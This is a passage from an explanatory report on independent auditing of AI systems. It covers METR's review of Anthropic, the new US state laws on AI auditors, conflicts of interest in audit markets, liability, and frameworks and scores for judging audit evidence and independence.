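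Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to decline the audit.

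METR's conduct in the autumn partly answers this criticism. It contradicted Anthropic's public account of the threshold and told readers how much evidence was missing. It also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. But this conduct gives METR no power over Anthropic, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

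Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing findings already threaten the independence of embedded evaluators. Developers also limit what outsiders can see, may give them very little time, and remain free to decide what to publish. METR, for example, had ten working days with Claude Mythos 5.1, which was enough time for only a small number of its own tests. Kalkar and colleagues fear that if this becomes normal, evaluators will put the developer's needs before the public's.

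### The White House accord and Illinois's law

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledges are voluntary.

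The White House added deadlines on 3 December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum internal standards and a board review are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors have no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and still have no findings a year later.

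Illinois has gone further. Kalkar and colleagues describe its law SB 315, enacted in July 2026, which requires large frontier developers to have qualified, independent professionals audit their assessments of catastrophic risk every year from 2028. Developers cannot withdraw from this duty as they could from a voluntary pledge. California and Connecticut have passed laws about who may do such work. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require an assessment every six months.

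The timing matters because METR found that Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the old rate. If that pace continued, the 13 months from December 2026 to January 2028 would bring roughly as much progress as two years used to. Auditors who come once a year could also miss a lot between visits.

### The harms these audits leave out

METR's Anthropic reviews and the Illinois law focus on catastrophic risks. An auditor could finish either kind of review without checking whether a model ranks women's job applications lower than men's, reveals a customer's medical history or gives bad advice to someone in debt.

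There are good reasons to give catastrophe special attention. The possible harm is enormous and hard to reverse, and much of the evidence exists only inside a few companies. Even a small probability can dominate the calculation:

expected deaths = probability of the event × deaths if it happens

The case for putting catastrophe first depends heavily on probabilities that researchers cannot yet measure well. If an event that would kill 100 million people has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths. If the chance is one in 10 million, the expected toll is 10. Auditors can, however, already measure discrimination in a hiring tool directly.

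Employment and privacy laws cover some everyday harms, but few public bodies have the staff or legal power to investigate how an AI laboratory trains its models. In a survey cited by Kalkar and colleagues, respondents thought independent verification was most useful where harm could be severe or irreversible, or where existing oversight was too weak. This supports auditing the largest developers, but it could equally support auditing an automated benefits system that wrongly cuts people's payments.

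Kalkar and colleagues object to treating the model as the main subject of an audit. The same model can draft emails and screen job applicants, but perhaps only the second use needs an independent check. An auditor who examines the model before release cannot know which applicants an employer will receive or how much weight its recruiters will give the model's scores. A finding about one version and use should not carry over to another without a new review. Kalkar and colleagues accept that many systems need no outside verification and want lawmakers to decide which do, based on factors such as the severity of the harm, the people affected and whether they can contest a decision.

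The researchers belong to organisations that work on AI evaluation and could benefit from a wider remit for auditors. They are still right that there is a gap, because New York's hiring audits and the EU's platform audits cover only some uses of AI. Closing it would not require a single auditor to examine everything. The risks that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover already include errors that harm users, theft of personal data and addiction to AI, though they do not mention discrimination by name.

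Auditors of everyday uses of AI will need information from the developers. An employer that builds a hiring tool on another company's model can test the tool's results for its own applicants, but it rarely has access to the training data or internal tests that might explain a disparity. Evaluators embedded at the developers may be able to see that material, but their work so far has not required them to look for disparities in hiring.

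## Who may act as an AI auditor

New York City requires employers to hire an independent auditor but does not license auditors, and METR needed no official approval to examine Anthropic. In 2026 California and Connecticut passed laws about AI auditors. California will designate organisations it considers competent and keep a register of AI auditors. Connecticut will try out up to five approved organisations. Neither state's law requires a company to have its AI audited.

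### The diagnosis in 2022

*Who Audits the Auditors?* described the problem four years earlier. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini listed 438 people and 189 organisations that audited algorithms or did closely related work. Only 1% of respondents to their anonymous questionnaire thought existing regulation was sufficient. Many of them sold or carried out audits and stood to gain from stricter rules, but they were also well placed to see how little the existing rules required.

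The researchers made six recommendations. Four years later, the three state laws follow one of them clearly:

| Recommendation in 2022 | What the three laws do |
|---|---|
| Require independent audits against clear standards | They do not require audits; California tells registered auditors to follow recognised standards where these exist |
| Tell people when an algorithm makes decisions about them | Nothing |
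| Disclose the main findings so that others can check them | Little; auditors report mainly to the company or the state |
| Consider real harm, including through incident reports | Connecticut can withdraw approval from an organisation if a model it verified does harm |
| Involve the people most likely to be harmed | California may consult consumer and labour groups about its rules, but auditors do not have to |
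| Evaluate auditors and perhaps accredit them | All three laws do some of this |

### What the three laws require of auditors

| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Connecticut HB 5222 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it creates | Optional state designation, with rules due by 1 January 2028 | Compulsory registration from 1 January 2029 for certain audits | A pilot from October 2027 to March 2031 |
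| Who qualifies | Auditors that satisfy a state agency of their expertise and independence | Auditors that file the required information and pay a fee | Up to five outside organisations that the state approves |
| What independence means | The auditee does not manage or control the auditor, and the fee does not depend on the result | No interest likely to impair judgment, no auditing of one's own work, and limits on changing jobs | Applicants submit their own policies |
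| What auditors disclose | A yearly report on methods, governance and funding | A public registry entry, and a full report to the auditee | Data and a yearly report to the state |
| What happens if they fail | The agency can suspend or end the designation | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General | The state can suspend or revoke approval |

Under the text of SB 813 published by the news organisation CalMatters, an auditor that wants to become an independent verification organisation must describe its qualifications and the tests it plans to use. California's Government Operations Agency will then judge whether the auditor can assess AI risks, has enough technical staff and manages its conflicts of interest. The agency has not yet written the detailed criteria.

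The agency can end a designation for conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records or weak cybersecurity, among other reasons. Designated organisations must report every year on their methods and on any funding changes that could affect their independence. They do not have to publish what they found at the companies they audited.

AB 1405 applies to more auditors but requires less proof of competence. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" from 2029 without registering. A covered audit checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Researchers such as Buolamwini and Gebru, who tested products for a study without a client, would probably not have to register.

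To register, an auditor lists any certifications it holds, but it does not need any. It also names the standards it uses and explains the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The people it assigns to an audit must together have the necessary skills, but the law requires no exam or advance check of those skills. Registered auditors must show their registration number in advertisements. A customer could mistake the number for official approval, although the registry must carry a warning that California does not endorse the auditors it lists.

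The law is more specific about independence. An auditor may not examine a system it helped to design or run. A firm may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the past 12 months, worked for the auditee and had significant responsibility for what the firm is auditing. The people conducting an audit may not seek or accept a job with the auditee while it is under way. An earlier draft extended that ban for 12 months after the audit, but the final law does not, so an auditor can give a company a favourable report and apply for a job there soon after the audit ends.

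Registered auditors must tell the auditee what they did not assess and which evidence they could not get. A similar public warning would have helped readers of HireVue's press release. But AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the auditee and doesn't require anyone to publish it.

California treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's own standards as meeting the law's rules on reports and independence. The state accountancy board, which already regulates them, investigates complaints against them. This avoids duplicate regulation, but it gives accounting firms an advantage over small specialist auditors, who have to learn a new set of rules.

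Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and audit firms may not punish employees who do so. The agency must give an auditor a chance to correct the problem before removing it from the registry. Like New York's enforcement of its hiring law, this system may miss many violations if the agency waits for complaints. Outsiders will rarely see the audit reports, and a company that receives a flattering report has no reason to complain.

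The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. Its representative, Laura Bennett, called the bill "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards, and warned that a registry without them would lead to audits of uneven quality (Citizen Portal). The final law only partly addresses this concern, because it requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

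### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut's governor signed HB 5222 on 2 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026). The pilot is set out in one section of this long consumer protection law, which also covers baby food and mould removal.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) requires each applicant to describe the harms it wants to prevent and to propose a definition of acceptable risk and ways to measure it. The Department of Consumer Protection can reject a weak proposal, but the law does not set a minimum standard. One organisation might accept one dangerous answer in every 10,000 medical questions and another only one in a million, yet both could call the models they approved "verified".

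Approved organisations must have a procedure for reassessing a model after a major change, such as new training data or a new use. They can lose their approval for several reasons, including a misleading verification process. They can also lose it if a model they verified causes a harm they claimed to guard against and the harm reveals a serious weakness in their methods. California's laws do not tie an auditor's status so directly to what happens after the audit.

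The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028. The evaluation may cover how many companies took part, whether the organisations met their targets for reducing harm, and how the pilot affected innovation (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222*, 2026). By then the pilot will have run for only 15 months, which is probably too little time to learn much about rare harms or how courts treat verified models.

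### Promises without a definition of an auditor

The companies that signed the White House accord in September promised to use outside auditors or evaluators. Desai objects that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits and would benefit if companies had to choose an accredited auditor. The objection is still strong, because a company could keep such a promise by hiring a firm that helped design the safeguards it audits.

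Illinois's SB 315 requires audits by competent and financially independent professionals, but it does not name a body to approve them, according to Kalkar and colleagues. California will approve auditors but does not require anyone to hire them.

### How lenient auditors win work

SB 813's ban on fees that depend on an audit's result stops a company from paying a bonus for a clean report, but not from hiring a different auditor the next year.

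The conflict of interest can develop without a bribe or a false statement:

1. A company chooses an auditor and pays the fee.
2. The auditor hopes the company will hire it again.
3. If the auditor reports serious problems, the company may switch to a competitor.
4. Auditors that report fewer problems keep more of their clients.
5. Strict auditors either lose work or become more lenient.

Suppose 200 companies share two auditors equally. The strict one criticises 40% of its clients each year and the lenient one criticises 10%. Half of the criticised companies switch. In the first year, the strict auditor loses 20 clients and the lenient one loses five, so the strict auditor is left with 85 and the lenient one has 115. The market settles when the same number of companies move in each direction:

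strict auditor's clients × 20% = lenient auditor's clients × 5%

This happens when the strict auditor has 40 clients and the lenient one has 160. The example assumes that the two auditors examine equally good companies and that neither changes its methods. In practice, the strict auditor might relax its standards long before losing 60% of its clients.

Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid rating agencies to grade their securities, and a bank that did not get the top grade from one agency could try another. Investors relied on those grades, many of which covered risky mortgages. X replaced FTI with a more cautious auditor, which fits this pattern, though X may have had other reasons.

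A reputation for strictness can help an auditor, because a clean report from a strict firm is worth more to a customer or an insurer. But this works only if readers can tell strict auditors from lenient ones, and they rarely see enough reports to do so.

### Disclosure and cooling-off periods

Disclosure is the least demanding remedy. Desai wants auditors to reveal any commercial relationships with the auditee before they start work. This would tell readers, for example, whether an auditor also earned consulting fees from the company. But the company would still choose the auditor. Publishing how often each auditor criticises its clients could help a company find a lenient one, unless customers used the same figures to discount that auditor's reports.

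Cooling-off periods deal with people who move between companies and auditors. California's 12-month rule makes people less likely to audit decisions they recently took part in. Kalkar and colleagues would also exclude anyone who owns shares in the auditee, or whose close family does. These rules do not remove the audit firm's interest in keeping a client.

Audit firms can also depend on a client for other work. AB 1405 bars auditors from reviewing their own work, but it does not ban all consulting for the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a stricter rule under which verification organisations may not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. They take the idea from the US law that limits what financial auditors may sell to their clients. ISO/IEC 42006 has a similar rule for certifiers.

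### Taking the choice away from the company

A regulator could choose the auditor and make the company pay. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) already has this power over financial firms. When it orders a review by a "skilled person", it can appoint the reviewer itself or let the firm do so, and the firm pays either way. A reviewer appointed by the FCA does not need to please the firm to get more work. This arrangement suits occasional reviews of a suspected problem, but a regulator would need many more staff to appoint auditors for every company each year.

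Kalkar and colleagues propose a pooled fund, which would also separate the company from the payment:

1. A law requires companies to pay a fee in advance, based on how much evaluation their systems are likely to need.
2. An oversight body decides which auditors are qualified and for which kinds of work.
3. A separately governed fund administrator asks qualified auditors for plans that set out their methods and the evidence they need.
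4. A committee compares the plans on expertise and security first, and considers price only among those that are good enough.
5. The company may object that an auditor is unqualified or has a conflict, but it cannot pick a replacement.
6. The administrator pays the auditor for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever the findings.

The administrator would not need to see the findings, so it could not easily reward or punish an auditor for them. Auditors would not earn more for finding more faults. Part of the fund would go into a protected reserve for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the companies nor the original auditor could block.

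In the example with 200 companies, this arrangement would stop clients from leaving the strict auditor. But it could create a different conflict of interest, since auditors would depend on the committee for work. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want the committee's members to serve fixed terms, disclose conflicts and follow published rules.

The precedents support parts of the design. Listed US companies must pay a fee to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects financial auditors. The fee does not pay for the audits themselves, and the companies still hire their own auditors. Drug companies' fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are a closer match, because they help pay for reviews of new drugs by a regulator that the companies cannot replace. But those reviewers work for the government.

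Voluntary audit funds are easier to set up but less secure. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta does not employ the board's members, but the board relies on the company to keep adding money. Companies could similarly stop paying into an audit fund if they disliked the results.

### Small firms and a small pool of experts

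Desai warns that if audits cost too much, smaller developers will go without them. Kalkar and colleagues would charge smaller companies less, and would accept simpler paperwork from small audit firms. California tells its agency to avoid duplicate work, where practicable, by letting companies reuse audits that meet similar requirements. These measures help, but many audit costs do not depend on the size of the company. A hiring tool built by a start-up with ten employees can need as much testing as a large vendor's.

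Finding independent experts may be harder. Few people can evaluate the most capable AI systems, and many of them have worked for the developers or belong to the same social and professional circles. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers who warn of a "monoculture" in which auditors and developers share the same ideas about which risks matter. Even honest auditors from that group might overlook the same problems as the developers.

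Strict conflict-of-interest rules reduce the number of eligible auditors. A rule against anyone who had ever worked for an AI developer would exclude some of the people who best understand how the models work. California's 12-month limit is a compromise. The state's working groups on audit standards must include both AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

Training could widen the pool of auditors. Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing auditors the way forensic laboratories test their staff, by slipping cases with known answers into their ordinary work. They also want audit teams to include people who know the setting in which a system operates. Disabled people, for example, could help test whether a tool works for disabled users. No criteria or institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet.

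### Who answers when an audited system does harm

Suppose a verified medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and injures a patient. The patient could sue the chatbot's developer, because none of these laws transfers the developer's responsibility to its auditor. The developer could try to use the audit in its defence.

In Connecticut, a company facing a private lawsuit over personal injury or property damage could show the court its verification if the state had approved the verifying organisation to cover that kind of harm. The company could not do so if it had acted recklessly, misled the organisation or ignored a correction the organisation required. The rule covers only these lawsuits, so a company could not use its verification against the state's Attorney General, or in a discrimination case by a rejected job applicant who claimed neither kind of loss.

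California's SB 813 covers any lawsuit claiming that an AI system caused harm. An early draft would have given certified developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft would have made courts presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The final law is much weaker, and treats an audit done to a recognised standard as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. It refers to an audit having taken place but not to whether the company passed, so the injured person's lawyers would have good reason to ask for the full report.

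The auditor may lose its registration or approval, but none of the three laws gives the patient a new right to sue the auditor or protects the auditor from lawsuits, so its liability would depend on general law. A draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would give licensed verification organisations immunity except for wilful misconduct.

The argument for immunity is that a small audit firm could not afford to pay for a disaster caused by a large developer's model, and might refuse the work. The argument against it is that liability gives auditors a financial reason to be careful:

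expected cost of a careless audit = chance of harm × chance that a court blames the auditor × damages

If a lenient audit carries a 1% chance of harm, a 10% chance that the auditor is blamed for that harm, and damages of $20 million, its expected cost to the auditor is $20,000. The auditor would still profit if leniency brought in an extra $50,000 of work. Liability alone may therefore be too weak a deterrent, but with immunity auditors would pay nothing for ordinary carelessness.

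A legal benefit for audited companies can also encourage them to choose lenient auditors. If every approved organisation's verification is admissible in court, a developer has a reason to choose the cheapest or most risk-tolerant one. The patient's lawyers could attack a weak verification, and a jury might give it little weight, but many disputes never reach a jury. Connecticut's officials could look for this problem in the data that approved organisations must share, for example by comparing how often each refuses to verify a model.

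## Can one assessment framework serve every audience?

Managers, customers and the public want different things from an AI audit, and researchers disagree about whether one framework can serve them all. Existing audits vary widely:

| Case | Who audits? | Who pays? | Criteria | Access | Who sees the result? | What follows from a bad finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca | A professional services firm | AstraZeneca | The company's own principles | Documents and interviews | Its managers | Managers decide |
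| HireVue | ORCAA | HireVue | Stakeholders' concerns; four-fifths rule | Interviews and the company's account of its tests | The public, at first only after signing an agreement | HireVue decides |
| pymetrics | Northeastern University researchers | pymetrics, through a grant | Four-fifths rule | Source code and data | The public | pymetrics gets 30 days to fix a problem before publication |
| New York hiring tools | An auditor the employer hires | The employer | Impact ratios, with no pass mark | Records from the employer or vendor | The public, in summary | Nothing under Local Law 144 |
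| *Gender Shades* | Two researchers | None of the audited companies | Error rates by skin type and gender | Black-box | The public | Companies may ignore it |
| Large EU platforms | Mostly big accounting firms | The platform | Duties in the Digital Services Act | Data, staff and premises | Regulators in full; the public with redactions | The platform must act or explain why not |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certifier | The supplier | The standard, with the supplier's own risk limits | Documents, interviews and sample records | Customers see the certificate | No certificate until the supplier corrects major failures |
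| METR at Anthropic | METR | Nobody, though METR uses the models free | Anthropic's risk claims and policy | Confidential records and interviews | The public, with redactions | Anthropic decides |

In six of the eight cases the audited organisation pays the auditor, and in all eight the auditor cannot order it to change or withdraw a system. The criteria differ much more. Auditors compared AstraZeneca and Anthropic with commitments the companies had written themselves, while the EU's criteria are duties set in law.

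### One framework for providers, models and applications

Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, propose a single structure for auditing the text-generating models behind chatbots and many other products. It has three layers:

- A governance audit covers the company that develops the model.
- A model audit tests the model before anyone adapts it for a particular product.
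- An application audit examines a product built on the model. The auditor asks whether its purpose is legal and ethical, and follows its effects on people over time.

Each layer supplies information to the others. Suppose a model audit finds that a model handles non-native English poorly, and another company builds a hiring tool on that model. The application auditor checks whether the tool accounts for the weakness. The model's developer then receives records of how the tool performs, and the next governance auditor checks whether the developer used them. Mökander notes that researchers who test AI systems seldom talk to those who study companies' procedures. The three layers combine the methods of both groups.

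At the model layer, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues want auditors to choose characteristics that matter ethically, that carry over into products and that existing tools can measure. Their examples are performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, truthfulness, and how hard it is to extract private training data. They leave most questions of discrimination to the application layer, because what counts as unjust discrimination depends on the setting and the country.

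Under the framework, managers and directors get the full governance report, regulators and companies that build on the model get selected evidence, and the public gets at least a summary of each application audit. However, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues would make only the governance and model audits compulsory, and use application audits more selectively. Job applicants and benefit claimants encounter AI through applications, so the audits that matter most to them would not be compulsory.

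Floridi, Holweg and colleagues (2022), in *capAI*, designed a procedure for the EU's AI Act while it was still a draft. A company reviews a system from design to retirement, using a list of 40 items. Each item goes to a particular person, such as a data scientist or product owner. The review produces three documents:

1. An internal review protocol, which the company keeps confidential but may disclose in a contract or lawsuit.
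2. A summary datasheet for the EU's public database of high-risk systems.
3. An external scorecard for customers and others, covering the system's purpose, values, data and governance.

*capAI* gives each audience a document, but the public scorecard leaves out the most useful results. The sample scorecard, for an invented shopping recommender, names the manager responsible, gives an address for complaints and discloses that the system uses customers' gender and age. It omits how well the recommendations work for women or older people, although the internal review covers whether data scientists tested for such differences. *capAI* suggests adding a numerical risk score, but a customer could not tell from a number what had gone wrong.

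A common framework makes systems easier to compare. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) makes this argument for a framework that covers leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and affected communities, from the first idea to monitoring after release. One-off audits may find the same faults, but they do not give organisations consistent expectations or let buyers compare products.

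### One body of evidence, several reports

Kalkar and colleagues would keep the evidence together and vary what each reader receives:

| Reader | What the reader receives |
|---|---|
| The audited company and the body that oversees auditors; a regulator or court where necessary | The full report, including confidential material |
| Anyone settling a dispute about the audit | The parts relevant to the dispute |
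| Insurers, buyers and companies that use another developer's model | Findings relevant to their own system or decision, without the developer's secrets |
| Lawmakers and standards bodies | Anonymous patterns from many audits |
| The public | Those patterns, and a statement of what the auditor examined, the overall result and its limits |

Under one approach, audit findings are "evidence, not verdicts", so an insurer could refuse to cover a tool that an employer is willing to use, and both could rely on the same finding. The audited company can dispute a finding, but any unresolved dispute stays on the record. An auditor can also report that there was too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company cannot pass by withholding evidence.

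The evidence is often hard to gather because it is in several places. A developer knows how it built a model, while the organisation using the model may know what happened to the people it scored. Sometimes nobody has recorded those outcomes. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside developer for data about its algorithm. When the state's auditors asked for that data, the agency could not provide complete, credible and timely data.

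Evidence collected for one question may also be useless for another. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) argues that the access, data and computing power an auditor needs depend on what the audit is meant to establish. Thousands of past hiring decisions can show whether a tool favours men, but not whether an attacker could make it reveal someone's CV.

This scheme has no category for rejected applicants and other people who want to challenge a decision. They receive the public statement, unless they go to court and the judge obtains the full report.

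### Different audits for different readers

Brundage and colleagues argue that a single kind of audit cannot serve every purpose equally well. A company that wants private advice can accept weaker evidence than a regulator that has reason to distrust the company. Using the lighter approach for every audit would fail people where they most need audits, while using the stricter one would make many companies pay for more checking than their systems require. The four assurance levels they propose are a compromise that varies the strength of the audit within one scheme.

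Stronger evidence does not help when readers disagree about the criteria. Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023) point out in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* that measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and recruiters judge 50 of the men and 30 of the women to be qualified. A tool that selects exactly those 80 people treats equally qualified applicants alike, but the impact ratio (women's selection rate divided by men's) is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60. To select men and women at the same rate, the tool would have to advance 20 unqualified women, turn away 20 qualified men, or do some of both. An auditor can report both measures, but cannot give a single verdict on the tool's fairness that satisfies everyone. The recruiters' judgments may also be biased.

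Readers also differ in how much risk they will accept. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) notes that the same failure can affect people differently, and asks auditors to explain which groups they involved and why. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects 1% of good candidates, an employer with plenty of applicants may hardly notice, but a candidate screened by the same tool at 30 employers may be rejected by all 30. Ema and colleagues add that the public may expect an audited system to be completely correct and safe, even when the auditor has checked only the company's internal controls.

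Wu (2024), in *Capturing the unobservable in AI development*, argues that auditors who start from fixed principles may miss problems the principles do not mention. AstraZeneca's auditor, for example, turned the principle of fairness into two statements to check. Interviews and documents collected after development may also leave out the options that developers rejected. Wu spent three months observing an AI team that built software to summarise diplomatic conferences, and proposes that auditors similarly record choices as developers make them. Such a record would help explain an unusual system, but would be expensive to produce and hard to compare with another company's.

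### Grading the audit itself

In September 2026 Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed that every audit report include three scores, each from 0 to 3, for the audit's independence and evidence. They designed the scores for AI agents, including agents that audit other agents.

| Score | Who controls the auditor? | What AI components do the auditor and the system share? | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed? |
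|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model, tools and hosting | The system, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Some tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different model version | The operator or provider, which controls the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee pays | At most a cloud service | Nobody after the record is made, though the provider could invent it beforehand |
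| 3 | A regulator or other third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No component that learns from data | Only someone who breaks into the secure hardware |

The middle score matters because an auditor that runs on the same model as the system may have the same blind spots. If each misses a given fault with probability *p*, and *r* measures how closely their misses are correlated:

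chance that both miss the fault = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If two reviewers each have a 10% chance of missing a fault (*p* = 10%) and their errors are independent, both miss it 1% of the time. If the correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0.5, both miss it 5.5% of the time. If *r* is 1, the figure is 10%, so the second reviewer adds nothing. Adding more AI reviewers may not help much. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

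The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. An audit by a regulator's appointee would score 3 for control, but its overall grade would still be 0 if the auditor used the company's own model and relied on the system's account of itself. Averaging the scores would hide that weakness.

The scores could also help readers compare audits that have little else in common. ORCAA and the Northeastern team would both get 2 for control because the companies paid them. ORCAA would probably get 0 for evidence because it relied on HireVue's account of its tests, while the Northeastern team might get 1 for the files that pymetrics supplied. An audit that a New York employer assigned to another of its own departments would get at most 1 for control. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that New York's law and ISO/IEC 42006 deal only with control, so readers learn nothing from them about the other two scores.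 The scale fits *Gender Shades* less well because nobody appointed the researchers and they had no enforceable access.

A genuine record can still mislead if it is incomplete. A company that applied the scheme to its own archive of web pages found 74 records of exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the size at which its software stopped reading. Nobody had altered the records, but they might cover only part of each page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state whether the check was completed, what it covered, and what the auditor left out and why. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a broader way to report the context of AI evaluations, either in a separate document or in a model's existing documentation.

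The scores have not been tested on real audits. In a numerical model, Ghanem and Al-Bander compared an outside firm that used the auditee's model family with an internal team that used a different one and had tamper-proof records. For the type of fault each was worst at finding, the outside firm found and reported 8.9% of the faults the system had missed, and the internal team found and reported 51.6%. These figures depend on values the researchers assumed. In the same model, the internal team also outperformed an audit that just met the suggested minimum for high-risk systems, although the team fell short of that minimum. Readers therefore need all three scores as well as the overall grade. A high grade for a badly designed audit provides only "well-attested irrelevance", so readers also need to know whether the auditor asked a useful question.

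### One evidence file for a CV-ranking model

An invented example shows how far one body of evidence can go. A supplier sells a model that scores CVs out of 100 for junior office jobs, and recruiters read only those that score at least 70. An auditor tests the model on 10,000 past applications, half from men and half from women. The resulting evidence file contains five facts that every reader needs:

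| Fact | What the file records |
|---|---|
| Version | Version 4.2, with a cut-off score of 70 |
| Use | Choosing which CVs a recruiter reads for junior office jobs |
| Criteria | An impact ratio of at least 0.8 for women and for people who have taken a long career break |
| Results | 0.92 for women; 0.50 for people with a long career break |
| Exclusions | Disability, CVs in other languages, job performance and later interviews |

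The tool advances 30% of people without a long career break and 15% of those with one. In the test, 20% of the women and 4% of the men had taken a long break, so the fault only slightly lowers the ratio of women's advancement rate to men's.

The supplier's board wants to know what the fault could cost. Suppose there is a 4% chance of a $3 million lawsuit in the next year, an expected cost of $120,000. Retraining the model would cost $50,000 and reduce the chance to 1%, which lowers the expected cost by $90,000 to $30,000, so the board approves it. If the chance had been 2% to begin with, retraining would have saved only $30,000 in expected legal costs, and a board that considered only cost would have rejected it, even though the same number of applicants would have lost out. The board's report also identifies the team that caused the problem and includes legal advice, which the supplier would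 not want to show its customers.

An employer considering the tool wants to know how it will perform on its own applicants. This employer recruits people returning to work, so 60% of its female applicants and 8% of its male applicants have taken long breaks. If the tool treats them as it treated people in the test, the result for women is much worse:

| Applicants | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio for women |
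|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's test | 1,470 of 5,000 (29.4%) | 1,350 of 5,000 (27.0%) | 0.92 |
| The employer's expected applicants | 144 of 500 (28.8%) | 105 of 500 (21.0%) | 0.73 |

The same version of the tool passes the four-fifths rule in the supplier's test but would probably fail it at this employer. The employer can estimate this only if its report includes the results for career breaks. It then needs to test the tool on its own applicants to check the estimate.

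Candidates want grounds to contest a decision. A public report on 10,000 applications can show that a long career break halves a candidate's chance of reaching a recruiter, but not why a particular woman's CV scored 64, or whether the software wrongly counted her two years of part-time study as a break. She needs the employer's record of her application to find out, and someone with the authority to correct it. An auditor can check beforehand that the employer keeps such records and has a working complaints process.

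The supplier might object that candidates who read about the fault will hide gaps in their CVs. This is a reason to keep the exact scoring formula secret, but candidates need the main finding to know there is anything to challenge.

A shared file makes it harder for a supplier to give its board and its customers different accounts. Anthropic's public report, for example, gave a vaguer account of how fast its research was accelerating than the private version METR read. Kalkar and colleagues' approach therefore works well for the facts that all readers need. But the employer needs further tests and the candidate needs evidence about one decision, so different reports from the same file are not enough.

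### What a common score cannot settle

Auditors can measure some ethical issues against a criterion that everyone agreed on beforehand. They can compare selection rates, count leaks of private data, or check whether a company answered complaints within the time it promised. The auditors Schiff and colleagues interviewed mostly kept to these kinds of issues.

Some harms that seem measurable still depend on the setting. Software can score how toxic a model's language is, but social groups disagree about what counts as toxic. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues warn that removing toxic language may suppress writing by or about marginalised groups. They recommend judging toxicity in each application instead of setting one standard for the underlying model.

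Good test results cannot settle whether a system should exist, just as a fairer ratio would not have given Twitter's users control over their own photographs. In the three-layered approach, an application with an unlawful or unethical purpose should not reach the market, however well its model performs. An auditor can check the purpose against the law, but the law may allow something that many people consider wrong.

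Assessing labour practices and environmental impact requires both facts and judgments. An auditor can find out what a developer paid the people who labelled its training data, compare it with the local minimum wage, and measure how much electricity a model uses. But these facts do not establish whether the pay was fair or whether the product was worth the electricity. The facts may also be hard to get. Kalkar and colleagues report that developers seldom disclose much about labour practices or environmental impact.

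*Impact Matters!* (2026) describes an audit method for sustainability and the public interest. The method treats the law as a negotiated minimum that every project must meet, and also examines each project's wider effects. Most of its questions are the same for every project, with a few adapted to each case. Its developers had used it for two audits, and they say comparing results from very different projects remains an open problem.

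Adding the results together would not solve that problem. Suppose hiring tool A scores 90 for fairness and 40 for environmental impact, while tool B scores 70 and 80:

| Weight on fairness and environment | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 75 | 73 |
| 50% and 50% | 65 | 75 |

Tool A ranks first with the first set of weights and tool B with the second. The auditor can measure the scores but has to choose the weights by judging what matters more. If the auditor doesn't explain that choice, readers may mistake the auditor's preference for a measurement.

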